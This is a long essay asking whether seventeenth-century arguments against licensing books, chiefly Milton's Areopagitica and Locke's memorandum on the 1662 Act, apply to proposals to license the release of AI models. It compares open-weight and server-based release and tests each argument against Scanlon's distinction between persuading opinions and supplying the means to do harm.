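# Do the arguments against licensing dangerous ideas apply to licensing dangerous AI capabilities?

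## What is being compared: permission to print and permission to release a model

Under press licensing, nobody may publish a work until an official has approved it. English governments licensed books, with interruptions, from the reign of Elizabeth I until 1695. The poet John Milton argued against the practice in his 1644 pamphlet *Speech For The Liberty Of Unlicensed Printing To The Parliament Of England*, better known as *Areopagitica*. Half a century later, the philosopher John Locke wrote against the last of the licensing statutes. Parliament let that statute expire, and later attempts to revive it failed.

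Governments and companies are now arguing about whether developers should need similar official permission before releasing an AI model. The models at issue answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks, and some of them could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Someone who thinks Milton and Locke were right about books needs to explain either why their arguments also apply to models or what makes models different.

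### Licensing and punishment after publication

A state can control what people publish either before or after publication. Under licensing, an author or printer submits the text and must wait for an official's approval before printing it. Under punishment after publication, people can print what they like without permission, but they can be taken to court if what they printed broke the law, for example by libelling a neighbour or inciting treason.

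Licensing and punishment after publication can target the same books, but they differ mainly in who has to act first. Under licensing, the publisher has to apply, and an official can stop the book by doing nothing. To punish a publication afterwards, the state has to find the book, bring a charge and persuade a court. Licensing also applies to everyone, so a harmless grammar book needs a licence just as a seditious pamphlet does, and printing it without one is an offence whatever it contains.

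Prior restraint is the broader legal term for any measure that stops a publication before it appears. A licensing rule is one example, and a court order forbidding a newspaper to print a particular document is another. The court order is much narrower, because the government has to go to a judge about one publication while everybody else carries on printing. An AI company is subject to licensing when the law requires it to ask permission before releasing a model. A company's own decision to keep a model to itself is not prior restraint, and neither is a publisher's decision to hold a work back.

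### How England licensed books

Before the Civil War, the Star Chamber, a royal court, issued the decrees that governed printing. Parliament abolished the court in 1641, which ended those controls. Unlicensed presses multiplied, and on 14 June 1643 Parliament restored licensing by an Order of both Houses. In its preamble, Parliament complained that people had set up private presses "in corners" and were publishing so much that nobody could track down all the offenders. The Order provoked Milton to write his speech.

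Under the Order, nobody could print, bind, stitch or sell a book, pamphlet or paper until a licenser had approved it and the printer had entered it in the register of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Either House of Parliament could appoint the licensers. The Order contained no test for them to apply. The nearest thing to one was the preamble's list of papers Parliament wanted to be rid of, including forged, scandalous, seditious and libellous ones.

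The Order went into much more detail on enforcement. Officers of the Company and of both Houses could search wherever they saw fit, seize and destroy unlicensed presses, and arrest the author and printer of an unlicensed work along with anyone who had stitched or distributed it. If people resisted, the officers could break doors and locks. The Company, the guild that policed the trade, profited from enforcement because the same Order forbade anyone to reprint its members' books without consent.

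None of this survived the return of the monarchy in 1660. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662*, explains that the new regime treated the wartime Parliament's ordinances as void because no king had assented to them. Charles II's ministers could still suppress a named title by proclamation, as they did with two of Milton's, arrest people for seditious libel, or prosecute under a new treason statute. Deazley points out that these methods either banned particular material outright or punished people after it was published. None of them allowed the government to vet works still in manuscript, and he traces the 1662 Act to the wish for that power.

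The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* was far more elaborate than the Order of 1643. Anyone who wanted to print a book or pamphlet had to register it with the Stationers' Company and get a licence for all of it, including the preface and dedication. Different officials licensed different subjects, and most of them could appoint someone else to do the reading.

| Subject of the book | Who could license it |
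|---|---|
| Common law | The Lord Chancellor or Lord Keeper, or one of the senior judges |
| English history and affairs of state | A principal Secretary of State |
| Heraldry and titles of honour | The Earl Marshal |
| Divinity, medicine, philosophy and every other science or art | The Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London |
| Books for printing within Oxford or Cambridge, except on law or government | The university's Chancellor or Vice-Chancellor |

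The listed subjects did not cover everything, so in 1663 the government gave Roger L'Estrange, the new Surveyor of the Press, the job of licensing the rest.

A licenser who approved a book had to certify in writing that it contained nothing against the Christian faith, the doctrine or discipline of the Church of England, the state, or "good life or good manners". The printer put the certificate at the front of the book, with the licenser's name. The licenser kept a copy of the manuscript so that nobody could add a passage after approval.

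The Act's first section also bans some content outright. It forbids heretical, seditious, schismatical or offensive books that assert any "Doctrine or Opinion" contrary to the Christian faith or to the teaching of the Church, and anything that might bring scandal on religion, the government, a corporation or a private person. Nearly all these harms occur when a reader believes what the book says. Medical and scientific books needed a licence like the rest, but the Act does not single out any technical content, such as poisons or gunpowder, as dangerous. Parliament wrote the statute with heresy and sedition in view, though the licenser's certificate ends with a loose phrase allowing for whatever else the nature of the work might require, so a bishop who disliked a treatise on poisons could perhaps have refused it on that ground.

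The Act controlled printing equipment as well as texts. It set the number of master printers at twenty, not counting the king's and the universities' printers, and reached that number by not replacing men who died. Most of them could keep two presses. Each had to give a £300 bond that he would print only licensed books. A carpenter who built a press, or a smith who forged the ironwork for one, had to tell the Stationers' Company whom it was for or forfeit £5. Books from abroad had to come in through the port of London, where the importer could open the packages only in front of a member of the Company and a scholar chosen by the bishops. A printer who broke the Act lost his trade for three years on a first conviction and for life on a second, and the judges could add a fine, prison or corporal punishment short of "Life or Limb". One of the Act's exemptions allowed a named stationer, John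 Streater, to go on printing as if it had never passed.

The Act was to last two years from 10 June 1662, but Parliament kept renewing it. It lapsed in 1679, was revived in 1685, and expired for good in May 1695. Deazley's account of how it ended contains little about liberty. In February 1695 the Commons refused, without a vote, to include the Act among the laws due for renewal, and the Lords put it back. A Commons committee then drew up its objections, which Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament and a close friend of Locke, reported to the House. The Lords gave way on 18 April. The committee warned of the "great Oppression" that a new licenser might bring, but most of its complaints were practical. The Act had not achieved its purpose, it restrained trade, and it had given the Stationers' Company a monopoly over the classical authors. The committee said the ordinary courts could deal with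 seditious and treasonable writers.

Only licensing ended in 1695. Seditious libel and treason remained crimes, so an author who no longer needed permission to publish could still go to prison for what they published.

### What a developer releases when it releases a model

A present-day AI model consists of program code and a very large collection of numbers, called weights. The code is short by comparison and often resembles code that is already public. Nearly all the differences between models are in the weights. To train a model, a developer starts with more or less random weights, runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and other data, and has a computer repeatedly make small adjustments to the weights to improve the output. Training can take months and cost a great deal of money. The resulting weights are a set of files, and anyone who has those files, the code to run them and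 enough computing power has the working model.

A developer can let the public use a model in two main ways. In the first, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents. A user sends a request through a website or an app, the model runs on those servers, and only the answer comes back. The developer can screen requests and answers for signs of misuse, keep records, and close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack. If it later discovers that the model reveals dangerous information, it can change the filters for every user at once or withdraw the model.

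The second way is an open-weight release. The developer publishes the model's weights so anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it. Altering it usually means training it a little more on new data, which costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. A hospital might do this to adapt a model to its own records without sending them to anyone else. A user can also train a model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and because the model runs on the user's machine, the developer can't filter its output or close the user's account. Open-weight release is now an ordinary commercial practice. CBS News reports in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that China has embraced it, and that researchers say it is helping the country close the gap in AI capability with the United States.

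An open-weight release cannot be undone. Each downloaded copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer, even on a computer with no internet connection. Anyone who has a copy can make identical ones for little more than the price of storage and pass them on through channels the developer does not know about. Nobody has a list of everyone who holds a copy. Taking down the original files stops new downloads from that address but does not affect existing copies. Releasing a safer version does not help much either, because the people the developer is most worried about have no reason to install it.

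The difference between releasing a model's weights and giving access through servers is large but not absolute. Withdrawing a model from a company's servers does not take back the answers it has already given, and a thief who copies the weights causes something close to an open-weight release without anyone's approval. The English authorities also could not recall a book once its readers had taken it home. But they had a chance to catch an edition early, because printing took time and the sheets stayed in a workshop to be stitched. The searchers of 1662 had power to seize books at that stage. A weights file has no such interval, because the first download is already a finished copy and can be the source of all the others.

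A licensing requirement would forbid a developer to release a model, as open weights, through servers or both, until an official approved it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that one bill before the US Congress in December 2026, the MONITOR Act, would require this approval for advanced models, and that two others, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous ones. Biological and cyber harm are among the stated grounds. An earlier text of *The Frontier Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, counts help with biological or cyber weapons as a catastrophic risk.

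### Testing the argument premise by premise

A model resembles a book in some ways and a dangerous machine in others. Its weights are information, which suggests that Milton's argument against licensing books applies to it, while its resemblance to a machine suggests that the argument is irrelevant. The resemblances alone do not show which of them matter.

A better method is to check whether an argument's premises are true in the new case, since it carries over only if they are. The Commons' complaint about monopoly, for example, rested on the premises that the Act let the Stationers' Company control who could print the classics and that this control made life worse for people who bought books. Together these were a good reason to let the Act lapse in 1695. But if a licensing law for models gives no guild any rights, the first premise is false of that law, and the complaint as the Commons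 made it does not apply. A slow and expensive approval process might still shut out small developers and so favour large ones, much as the Act favoured the Company. That is a new premise about the effects of approval on small developers, though, and it needs evidence that the history of the Act does not provide.

The committee's remark that the courts can deal with seditious writers under ordinary law is harder to judge. It assumes that punishment after publication comes soon enough, and deters enough people, to keep the harm tolerable. That may well have been true of pamphlets. Whether it is true of a model file that lets its holder do damage directly and cannot be recalled depends on the models and the people who might misuse them.

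If a premise is false of models, the argument built on it no longer supports a freedom to release them. This does not show that licensing would be wise, since it might still do more harm than it prevented, for reasons that never came up in the seventeenth century. A premise can also hold for some releases but not others. A small model that drafts letters and a large one that finds unknown flaws in banking software are both sets of weights, but a claim about the harm that weights can do may be right about only one of them.

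Milton and Locke argued against licensing books with claims about truth, about readers, about the sort of person who becomes a licenser, and about whether licensing works. Any one of these claims could hold for AI models while the others fail, so each needs its own test.

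## The case Milton and Locke made against licensing books

Milton wrote *Areopagitica* as a speech to the Lords and Commons, but he meant it to be read. He took the title from a written oration by the Athenian Isocrates. He published the pamphlet without the licence that the Order of 1643 required. The publisher's note to Jebb's 1918 edition records that Milton put his own name on the cover and left off the printer's. He supported Parliament in its civil war with Charles I, and he asked it only to repeal the licensing clause, not the part of the Order that protected each man's right in the books he owned.

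Milton argued that licensing was invented by people Parliament would be ashamed to be associated with, and that reading is worth the risk whatever the book. He also argued that Parliament's licensing order would fail to suppress the scandalous and seditious books it was aimed at, and that it would discourage learning and hold back truth.

Milton's argument about who invented licensing is his weakest, and he knew it. He finds that magistrates in Athens and Rome concerned themselves with only two kinds of writing, the blasphemous and the libellous, and that they dealt with a work after it had appeared. The judges of Athens burned Protagoras's books and banished him, but nobody had vetted his manuscript. Milton traces the rule that a book needs approval before printing to the Council of Trent and the Spanish Inquisition, an origin that counted against it with a Protestant Parliament. But he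 grants that bad men may invent a good thing, and asks his readers only to hold licensing suspect until he has examined it on its merits.

### The reader's judgement

Milton starts from St Paul's saying that to the pure all things are pure, and applies it to knowledge as well as food. Neither knowledge nor books can defile a person whose will and conscience are sound. He thinks books are in one respect safer than food, because bad meat will not nourish even a healthy stomach, but a careful reader can use a bad book to recognise an error, refute it and warn others. A reader with a corrupt mind, meanwhile, can put even the best book to evil use.

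Milton argues that the harm a book does depends on what the reader makes of it, so banning the book does not remove the cause of the harm. A covetous man who loses all his treasure, he says, is still covetous. A wise man can find gold in a worthless volume, while a fool will be a fool with the best book or with none, so licensing deprives wise readers without helping foolish ones. Milton also compares books to the drugs and minerals from which a skilled person makes medicines. Children and "childish men" lack that skill and can be urged to leave such things alone, but he doubts that any licenser could make them do so.

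Milton has more difficulty with the biblical case of Ephesus, where St Paul's converts burned their books of magic. A defender of licensing could cite the burning as a precedent, and the converts had used these books to do things, which set them apart from heretical books. Milton replies that the men burned their own property, in remorse, and that no magistrate ordered it. He adds that "these men practised the books", whereas somebody else might have read them to some useful purpose. He therefore separates reading a book from carrying out what it teaches, and puts the fault in the practice. He makes this point in half a sentence and does not say what a magistrate should do about a manual whose readers intend to practise it.

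Some of Milton's own examples suggest that a sound will is not protection enough. He reports that the theologian Jacobus Arminius, an acute man, set out to refute an anonymous discourse written at Delft and was converted by it. He also complains that Jesuit commentaries had corrupted many English priests and doctors. If a learned man who reads in order to refute can end up holding what Milton regards as false doctrine, then knowledge sometimes does defile the well-intentioned. Milton could answer that Arminius still had to weigh the discourse and be persuaded, and that he judged badly. That is a weaker claim than St Paul's, but the argument needs only that a book's harm must pass through a reader's judgement, even though that judgement may fail.

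Milton's respect for judgement also led him to call licensing an insult. An author who has studied for years and consulted his friends must appear in print like a schoolboy with his guardian, and only with the approval of a hurried official who may be younger and less able. He thought licensing insulted readers too, because a government that dares not trust people with an English pamphlet treats them as giddy and weak. Milton remarks that if a court convicted a man of publishing scandalous errors and ordered him to submit all his future writing to an examiner, everyone would see this as a disgraceful punishment, yet Parliament had imposed it on a whole nation that had not offended.

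### Virtue and truth under trial

Milton thinks that meeting evil in books does sound readers good, which is a stronger claim than that it does them no harm. In his view, people are not born innocent, and they become better by trial, by knowing what vice offers and refusing it. So he cannot praise "a fugitive and cloistered virtue". His model is Guyon, the knight of temperance in Edmund Spenser's *The Faerie Queene*, whom the poet sends through the cave of Mammon and a garden of pleasures so that he can see, know and abstain. Milton argues that people need some acquaintance with vice and that reading is the safest way to get it.

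Milton supports this with theology. God gave Adam reason, and "reason is but choosing". An Adam who could not choose wrongly would have been a puppet and deserved no praise. Milton also says God values the growth of one virtuous person above the restraint of ten vicious ones. So he accepts that free reading does some harm, but thinks the good outweighs it. The vices he has in mind here are mostly lust, gluttony and greed, which do much of their damage to the people who have them.

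Milton makes a similar case about belief. Somebody who holds a true doctrine only because the pastor or the Assembly of clergy said so is "a heretic in the truth". He describes a rich tradesman who finds religion too complicated to manage and hands it over to a respected clergyman, whom he feeds and lodges. When the clergyman goes out in the morning, the tradesman is left to trade all day without his religion. Milton also describes a parish minister who can preach for a lifetime from other men's notes so long as no bold book attacks them. Both men may hold correct opinions, but neither could say why they are correct, and licensing lets them avoid finding out. That would be a loss even if open debate sometimes led people to false beliefs.

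Milton thinks truth will win an open contest with falsehood. "Let her and Falsehood grapple," he writes of Truth, and asks who ever knew her to lose "in a free and open encounter". Openness matters to him because a false teacher who publishes gives his opponents a text to refute, while one who goes privately from house to house does not, and Milton thinks the private teacher more dangerous. But he offers little evidence that truth wins, beyond the question itself. Elsewhere in the pamphlet he says that nations have lost truths which later ages did not recover, and that a new truth at first looks uglier and less plausible than many errors. He could reply that somebody had suppressed the lost truths, so the encounter was never free. But new truths would look just as ugly in an open debate, and he does not say how long they might take to win.

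His other reason for protecting debate, that much of the truth is still missing, does not depend on such confidence. Milton compares truth to the Egyptian god Osiris, whom Typhon cut into pieces that Isis then went about gathering. He says the friends of truth will not find all her pieces before the second coming of Christ. If he is right, Parliament has no complete doctrine to check a manuscript against, and a licenser may stop a discovery without anyone knowing what they have lost. Milton had travelled in Italy and visited Galileo, by then an old man and a prisoner of the Inquisition because of his astronomy. Italian scholars told Milton that for years nobody there had written anything but flattery and bombast.

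### Good and evil in the same books

A licenser is supposed to let good books through and stop bad ones. Milton denies that anyone can do this, because good and evil in this world "grow up together almost inseparably". He thinks they are at least as thoroughly mixed as the seeds Psyche had to sort in the myth. He also draws on the parable of the wheat and the tares, in which the sorting has to wait for the angels at the end of the world.

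Milton does not separate a claim about knowledge from a claim about effects. The first is that good and bad books may look so alike that an official cannot tell them apart. That is a matter of degree, and a better official would make fewer mistakes. The second is that the "matter" of virtue and sin is the same, so removing one removes the other. If one reader learns temperance from a book and another learns vice from it, an official who understood the book perfectly would be no better able to remove the harm and keep the benefit.

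Milton's best example is the Bible. If fear of infection is a reason to ban a book, the Bible would have to be banned, because it reports blasphemies and describes the desires of wicked men with some elegance. The early Church Fathers would have to be banned too, because they describe more heresies than they manage to refute. A writer cannot refute a heresy without stating it, so the books a licensing church most needs would fail its test.

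Milton concludes that a law is frivolous if it restrains things "uncertainly and yet equally working to good and to evil". By "equally" he is making an estimate about books taken together, so he would need a further argument to protect a book that did great harm and hardly any good. He admits that some books are "partly useful and excellent, partly culpable and pernicious", but says only that Parliament would have to hire still more officials to cut out the bad passages.

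### The people who would do the licensing

Even if the sorting were possible, Milton thinks that nobody fit to do it would take the job. A person who decides which books may be published should be unusually learned and judicious, and he thinks no such person would agree to read books and pamphlets they had not chosen, at all seasons, often at enormous length and in barely legible handwriting. The licensers of his day were already making excuses to authors who kept coming back for a licence. He predicts that their successors will be "ignorant, imperious, and remiss, or basely pecuniary".

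Better pay and a shared workload might answer that objection, but not Milton's others. A licenser's commission requires him to pass only what most people already accept, so even a judicious one will strike out whatever is new. If he deletes a daring sentence from the work of a great dead author, posterity never learns that it was there. Milton also argues that learned men are the first to pick up errors from books, as Arminius did, and the licenser reads more suspect books than anyone, so Parliament would have to believe him infallible to rely on him. When a bookseller in the pamphlet invokes the state's authority, an imaginary reader replies that the state may be his governor but not his critic, because it can choose the wrong licenser as easily as a licenser can misjudge an author.

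Milton also objected to who would hold the licensing power. He reports a suspicion that old monopolists in the book trade had slipped the licensing clause into the Order for their own advantage. He was angrier about the clergy. Some of the Presbyterian ministers who now favoured licensing had been "little better than silenced from preaching" under the bishops, and had published unlicensed books themselves. He warned that if they took over the bishops' licensing powers, people would conclude that bishops and presbyters were the same under two names.

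Even honest licensing can delay a book or make it worse. A good writer may think of improvements a dozen times while his book is being printed, but the printer does not dare change the text the licenser approved. The author must then find the same licenser each time while the press stands idle, or publish a worse book than he could have written.

### Why the Order would miss its target

Londoners could see that licensing under the Order had not stopped even the publication that must have annoyed Parliament most. Every week the king's party published *Mercurius Aulicus*, a newsbook that attacked Parliament, and freshly printed copies circulated in the city.

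Milton argues that any version of the Order Parliament could tolerate would be too weak to work. To enforce it properly, officials would have to list and recall every unlicensed book already in print, hold all foreign books at the port until somebody had read them, and eventually keep a catalogue of offending printers abroad and shut out everything they produced. By then, he says, Parliament would have rebuilt the system of Trent and Seville, which it abhorred.

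Milton doubts that stricter licensing would succeed either, because opinions and bad habits spread in so many other ways. Christianity spread across Asia before anyone there had seen a written Gospel, and heresy reaches ordinary people through teachers, who don't need books. Italy and Spain have had the Inquisition at its strictest, and Milton can't see that their people are any more honest or chaste. Plato did propose that poets submit their verses to magistrates, but for an imaginary city that controlled everything else too. To get the same effect in England, the state would have to license songs, dances, clothes and conversation, and twenty licensers would not be enough to inspect the lutes and guitars. Milton compares anyone who expects licensing to work to a man who tried to pen in crows by shutting his park gate. He adds that suppression may even help the sects, because readers suspect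 that a forbidden book has some truth in it. Here he borrows from Francis Bacon, who had observed that punishing writers adds to their authority.

The example of *Mercurius Aulicus* shows how badly officials enforced one Order in one city during a war, and another government might do better. The point about songs and teachers is more general, since it would apply however good the officials were. A defender of licensing could still say that a rule which stops some bad books is better than no rule. Milton grants that a state may withdraw the matter of sin from some people for a time, but answers that "the sin remains entire". That answer depends on his earlier claim that the harm lies in the reader's will. If a book could do harm by itself, keeping it from half its readers would prevent some of that harm.

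### What Milton conceded

This case against licensing is compatible with books being dangerous, and Milton says they can be. Before making his argument, he agrees that church and state must watch books closely and, where necessary, "confine, imprison, and do sharpest justice on them as malefactors". He describes books as alive, and as vigorous as the dragon's teeth of Greek legend, which grew into soldiers after a hero sowed them. Books scattered about, he writes, also "may chance to spring up armed men". He was writing during a civil war, to people who blamed pamphlets for some of it. But he also warns that, because books are alive, whoever destroys a good one "kills reason itself".

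Milton objects to judging books before they are published. Until the Inquisition, he says, books came into the world as freely as children, and none had to stand trial before it was born. If one proved a monster, nobody denied that the authorities could justly burn it or sink it in the sea. At the end of the pamphlet he recommends an earlier order of Parliament under which nobody could print a book without registering the printer's name, and preferably the author's too. If a book then turned out to be mischievous or libellous, "the fire and the executioner" would be the best remedy. He may have meant only that the public hangman should burn the book, a familiar ceremony, but the phrase is harsh. His own pamphlet had no printer's name on the cover, even though he was praising an order that required the name to be registered.

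Milton would not extend toleration to everyone. He argues that it is wiser to tolerate many opinions than to compel everyone, but adds that he does not mean "tolerated popery, and open superstition". He says Roman Catholicism would destroy all other religions and the authority of civil governments, so the state should destroy it after trying every charitable means of winning back the misled. He also holds that no law can permit what is absolutely evil or impious. He wants Parliament to tolerate "neighbouring differences, or rather indifferences", by which he means disputes among Protestants. Cambridge University Library calls the freedoms he advocated "partial and restricted", which seems fair.

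Milton's exception for popery shows that he would let a government suppress a doctrine because of what its followers would do if they came to power. He trusted open argument to deal with error among people who would allow that argument to continue. But he nowhere proposes a licenser for Catholic books, and he argues earlier that scholars must have works of religious controversy, the most infectious books of all, if learning is to survive.

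### Milton as a licenser

In 1649, after Parliament had executed the king, the new Council of State made Milton its Latin Secretary, to draft letters to foreign governments. His duties grew to include licensing, and for most of 1651 he was the official licenser of *Mercurius Politicus*, the weekly newsbook that supported the government. He had also approved a Latin edition of the Racovian Catechism, a statement of belief by Polish Christians who denied the Trinity. Parliament ordered the book burned in 1652 and investigated how it came to be printed. According to a Dutch diplomat, Milton said in his defence that he had published a tract against prohibiting books and had acted on that opinion.

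Milton's later work as a licenser does not make his earlier arguments unsound, but it does bear on one of them. He had predicted that no learned man would accept a licenser's post and that no licenser would pass anything but received opinion. He then accepted such a post himself and passed a book that nearly every church in Europe regarded as heresy. But his superiors called him to account for it, and a licenser with a livelihood to protect would have become more cautious.

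### Locke on the Act of 1662

John Locke approached the subject as a political adviser. Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on Locke's Second Treatise on Government (1690)*, describes a small circle of friends who called themselves "the College" and tried to promote legislation through one of their members, Edward Clarke. Clarke was the member of Parliament who later carried the Commons' objections to the Lords. The other members were Locke and the lawyer John Freke. In 1693, when Parliament was about to renew the Licensing Act, Locke asked Clarke to consider book buyers as well as booksellers. He then wrote a memorandum criticising the Act, which Deazley dates to 1694, in time for the session that let the Act lapse.

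Locke's memorandum leaves out Milton's theology and criticizes the statute's provisions, beginning with its list of forbidden books. He objects that words like "offensive" are so general that they mean whatever the rulers of church and state want, and only books that suit those rulers will pass. He asks who can be sure that belief in the earth's motion will not turn out to be a heresy, as belief in people living on the far side of the globe once was. Milton had complained mainly about the sort of man who becomes a licenser, but Locke's objection would apply even to an honest and learned one, because the Act gives him no definite rule to follow.

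Locke then compares printing with speech. In a passage reproduced in Free Speech History's *1695*, he says he does not see why a man should not be free to print "whatever he would speak", and to answer for both in the same way if he breaks the law. Nobody in England needed a licence to talk, but a man who talked treason in a tavern could expect to answer for it in court. Locke wanted the same rule for the press. An opponent might say that print is different because a pamphlet reaches far more people than a voice does. Locke did see another difference, which is that a pamphlet can appear without anyone knowing who produced it, so it may be harder to find someone to arrest than it is with a speaker.

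Locke proposed that nobody should print or sell a book without the printer's or bookseller's name on it, under heavy penalties, whatever the book contained. The person named would answer for anything unlawful in it as if he had written it, unless he could produce the person who gave it to him. Deazley quotes Locke as writing that this "is all the restraint ought to be upon printing". The proposal is very close to the rule about registering names that Milton had praised fifty years before. Both men wanted to punish authors and printers after publication, and saw that the courts could not do so unless they knew whom to charge.

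Locke's best-known argument is that gagging a man for fear that he will talk heresy or sedition makes no more sense than putting him in fetters for fear that he will use violence if his hands are free. He says this reasoning would end in imprisoning everyone the government suspects. The argument relies on his readers' existing belief that the law should leave people's hands free and punish those who strike, even though almost everyone is able to hit a neighbour. A supporter of licensing has to explain why speech and printing should be restricted in advance when people's hands are not. Locke doesn't try to show that speech is harmless or that truth will win, and his argument doesn't require him to.

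### Trade grievances and the Commons' reasons

These passages are only a small part of the memorandum. Deazley shows that Locke directed most of his anger at the "lazy, ignorant Company of Stationers", whose monopoly over the ancient authors left scholars with expensive, badly printed editions. He also resented the power to search houses on suspicion of unlicensed books. Kemp (2019), in *Locke the Censor, Locke the Anti-Censor*, remarks that readers looking for a great defence of press freedom find the memorandum "mired in mundane book trade issues". Free Speech History goes further and says that Locke did not lobby for a free press at all.

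That seems too strong. Locke's passages on gagging and on printers' names are about what the state may do to people who publish, and better editions of Cicero would not have met those objections. Kemp credits the historian Mark Goldie with correcting an influential belief that Locke was willing to keep some licensing in a new Act. Goldie reads Locke as wanting no censorship before publication. Locke held that principle, though he wrote less about it than about the price of books.

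The reasons the Commons gave in April 1695 for ending licensing in England closely follow the memorandum, and Deazley finds in them the same lack of interest in liberty of the press. Apart from a warning about oppression, the committee's objections were practical. In Deazley's summary, nobody argues that truth prevails in open debate or that reading bad books exercises virtue.

Many members of the Commons did not oppose licensing itself. On 11 February 1695, the day they refused to renew the old Act, they appointed a committee under Clarke to draft a replacement. According to Deazley, the committee's bill dropped licensing for philosophy, science and the arts but kept it for divinity, law, history and affairs of state. The bill died in committee, chiefly because it did not protect the Stationers' property in their books. Clarke and Freke told Locke that the bishops had joined in the complaint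 about property because it was "a very popular word, which Licensor is not". Over the next ten years members tried at least a dozen times to regulate the press by statute, but passed only one measure, against blasphemy.

The country therefore had to rely on punishment after publication. In May 1695 the Lords Justices, governing on the king's behalf, confirmed that libel was still a crime, and the Secretaries of State kept issuing arrest warrants. Yet Deazley reports that for the next fifteen years ministers seldom acted unless Parliament pressed them or the criticism was unusually hostile or persistent. Newspapers multiplied so fast that Robert Stephens, the Messenger of the Press, could not keep track of them. Locke was right that the law already gave the government enough power, but it is less clear that this power did much to deter anyone. Parliament's failure to bring back licensing may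 mean that members found the result tolerable, or only that they could not agree on a replacement.

### The six premises

Milton, Locke and the Commons committee opposed licensing for partly different reasons, and someone could reject several of those reasons and still oppose licensing because of the others. Apart from the theology and the complaints about trade, their case rests on six premises.

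1. A book does harm only through the judgement of a reader, who has to believe it or choose to act on it. Milton held this. Locke did not need it, since his comparison with fetters concerns violence that people do with their hands.
2. Open encounter with error does good, because it strengthens people's virtue and their grasp of the truth. Of the three, only Milton argued for this.
3. Nobody can sort the good from the bad beforehand, either because they look alike or because the same book does both good and harm. Milton made both claims. Locke came close to the first when he wondered whether the motion of the earth might count as heresy.
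4. Nobody is fit to hold the power to license. Milton thought the post would attract the ignorant and the corrupt, and would make even a good licenser timid. Locke thought that vague words would let those in office ban whatever they disliked, and the Commons committee feared oppression by a new licenser.
5. Licensing does not stop the publications it is meant to stop. Milton argued this at length, and the Commons committee said it of the Act of 1662.
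6. Punishment after publication is enough to deal with the harm that books do. Milton, Locke and the Commons committee all held this, and Milton and Locke added that printers must be identifiable.

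## Opinions and operational capabilities: is there a difference in kind?

Milton thought a book can do harm only through the judgement of a reader, who has to believe it or choose to act on it. This was true of most of the books that worried the English licensers, such as seditious pamphlets and tracts denying the Trinity.

People who want to control AI models reply that some information does harm without persuading anyone. A man who already means to poison his neighbours becomes more dangerous when he learns a method that works, even though his opinions haven't changed. In this section, an opinion is a claim or argument that can do harm only by persuading someone. An operational capability is the power to carry out a task, which a person can use without changing their mind about anything.

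Milton's premise protects books in particular only if it means that a publication does harm by changing what a reader believes or thinks worth doing. A working method, such as a recipe for poison, can do harm without changing either. The premise would cover the recipe if it meant only that a human decision comes between the publication and the harm, but the same is true of a bottle of poison, and few people would conclude that the law must leave poisons alone.

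Milton's remark that a covetous man who loses his treasure is still covetous depends on this narrower meaning. It is a good answer if the aim is to reform the sinner, but taking away a burglar's crowbar may prevent a theft even if the burglar stays just as greedy.

### Scanlon's inventor

In *A Theory of Freedom of Expression*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1972) imagines an inventor who hates humanity and discovers a simple way to make nerve gas at home. Scanlon thinks the law may stop the inventor from handing out the recipe just as clearly as it may stop him from handing out free cans of the gas. Both would give ordinary people a far greater power to hurt one another, and it does not matter to Scanlon that the recipe is made of words.

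Scanlon then imagines a theological tract that will predictably cause a schism and a bloody civil war. The war might kill as many people as the gas would, but he denies that these deaths would justify banning the tract.

The two cases differ in how the words lead to the deaths. The tract gives people what they take to be good reasons for fighting. The recipe works by "providing them with the means to do what they wanted to do anyway". Scanlon turns the contrast into a rule that he calls the Millian Principle, after John Stuart Mill. Under this rule, a government that wants to restrict expression by law can never count two sorts of harm in favour of the restriction:

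- harm that consists in people coming to hold false beliefs because of what they read or heard;
- harm from acts that people commit merely because the expression led them to think those acts worth performing.

The principle limits the reasons a government may give for restricting speech, but does not make any kind of speech immune. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"* (2012), a set of teaching notes, points out that the same act may be protected from one kind of interference but not another. A city could stop a man from preaching through a loudspeaker at three in the morning because he wakes the neighbors, but not because they might come to agree with him.

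Scanlon defends the principle by asking what authority a state could have over people who regard themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. Such people decide for themselves what to believe and how to weigh reasons for acting. They can accept that the state will punish them for breaking a law, but they cannot also let it decide which arguments about breaking the law they may hear, because they would then have no independent way to judge whether they ought to obey. The state would need that power to ban the tract but not to ban the recipe, because a citizen who has never seen the recipe is no worse at judging whether it is wrong to gas people.

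This makes Scanlon useful to someone who wants to license models but thinks Milton was right about books. Scanlon does not assume that readers are wise or that truth wins in the end. He protects opinions even when they lead to slaughter, whereas Milton would have let the authorities burn a harmful book after it was published. Yet Scanlon still allows the state to stop people from distributing the recipe.

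### Reasons and means in the same sentence

The MIT notes test Scanlon's distinction with a bank robbery. Telling a would-be robber that a certain bank has lax security could give the robber a reason to choose that bank, or it could be part of the means of robbing it. The notes also ask why the principle does not protect a person who gives away the combination of the safe. If the robber decides that the job is worth doing because the combination means it will succeed, the harm looks like the second sort on Scanlon's list.

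The word "merely" in the principle partly answers this. The combination would open the safe for a robber who had made up her mind a year ago, so it does more than make robbery look attractive. A fair test is whether the words would make someone who already wants the harmful result more likely to achieve it. The tip about lax security passes too, because it helps a determined robber pick her target, but it may also tempt a waverer who would otherwise not have attempted a robbery. Scanlon could say that the law may count the help and must ignore the temptation. That distinction is clear in principle, but no court could tell how much of the harm came about in each way.

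A worse problem with using the distinction to settle what the state may control is that a great deal of harmless publishing supplies means, including chemistry textbooks, locksmiths' manuals and reports of software flaws. If supplying means were enough to justify a licence, every technical library would need one. In the 2005 article *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh argued that the law should generally protect information that helps criminals, because it usually helps other people as well. He allowed a few exceptions, including one for information that could cause harm on the scale of a nuclear attack or a plague, even if it also has lawful uses. That exception depends on how much harm the means can do.

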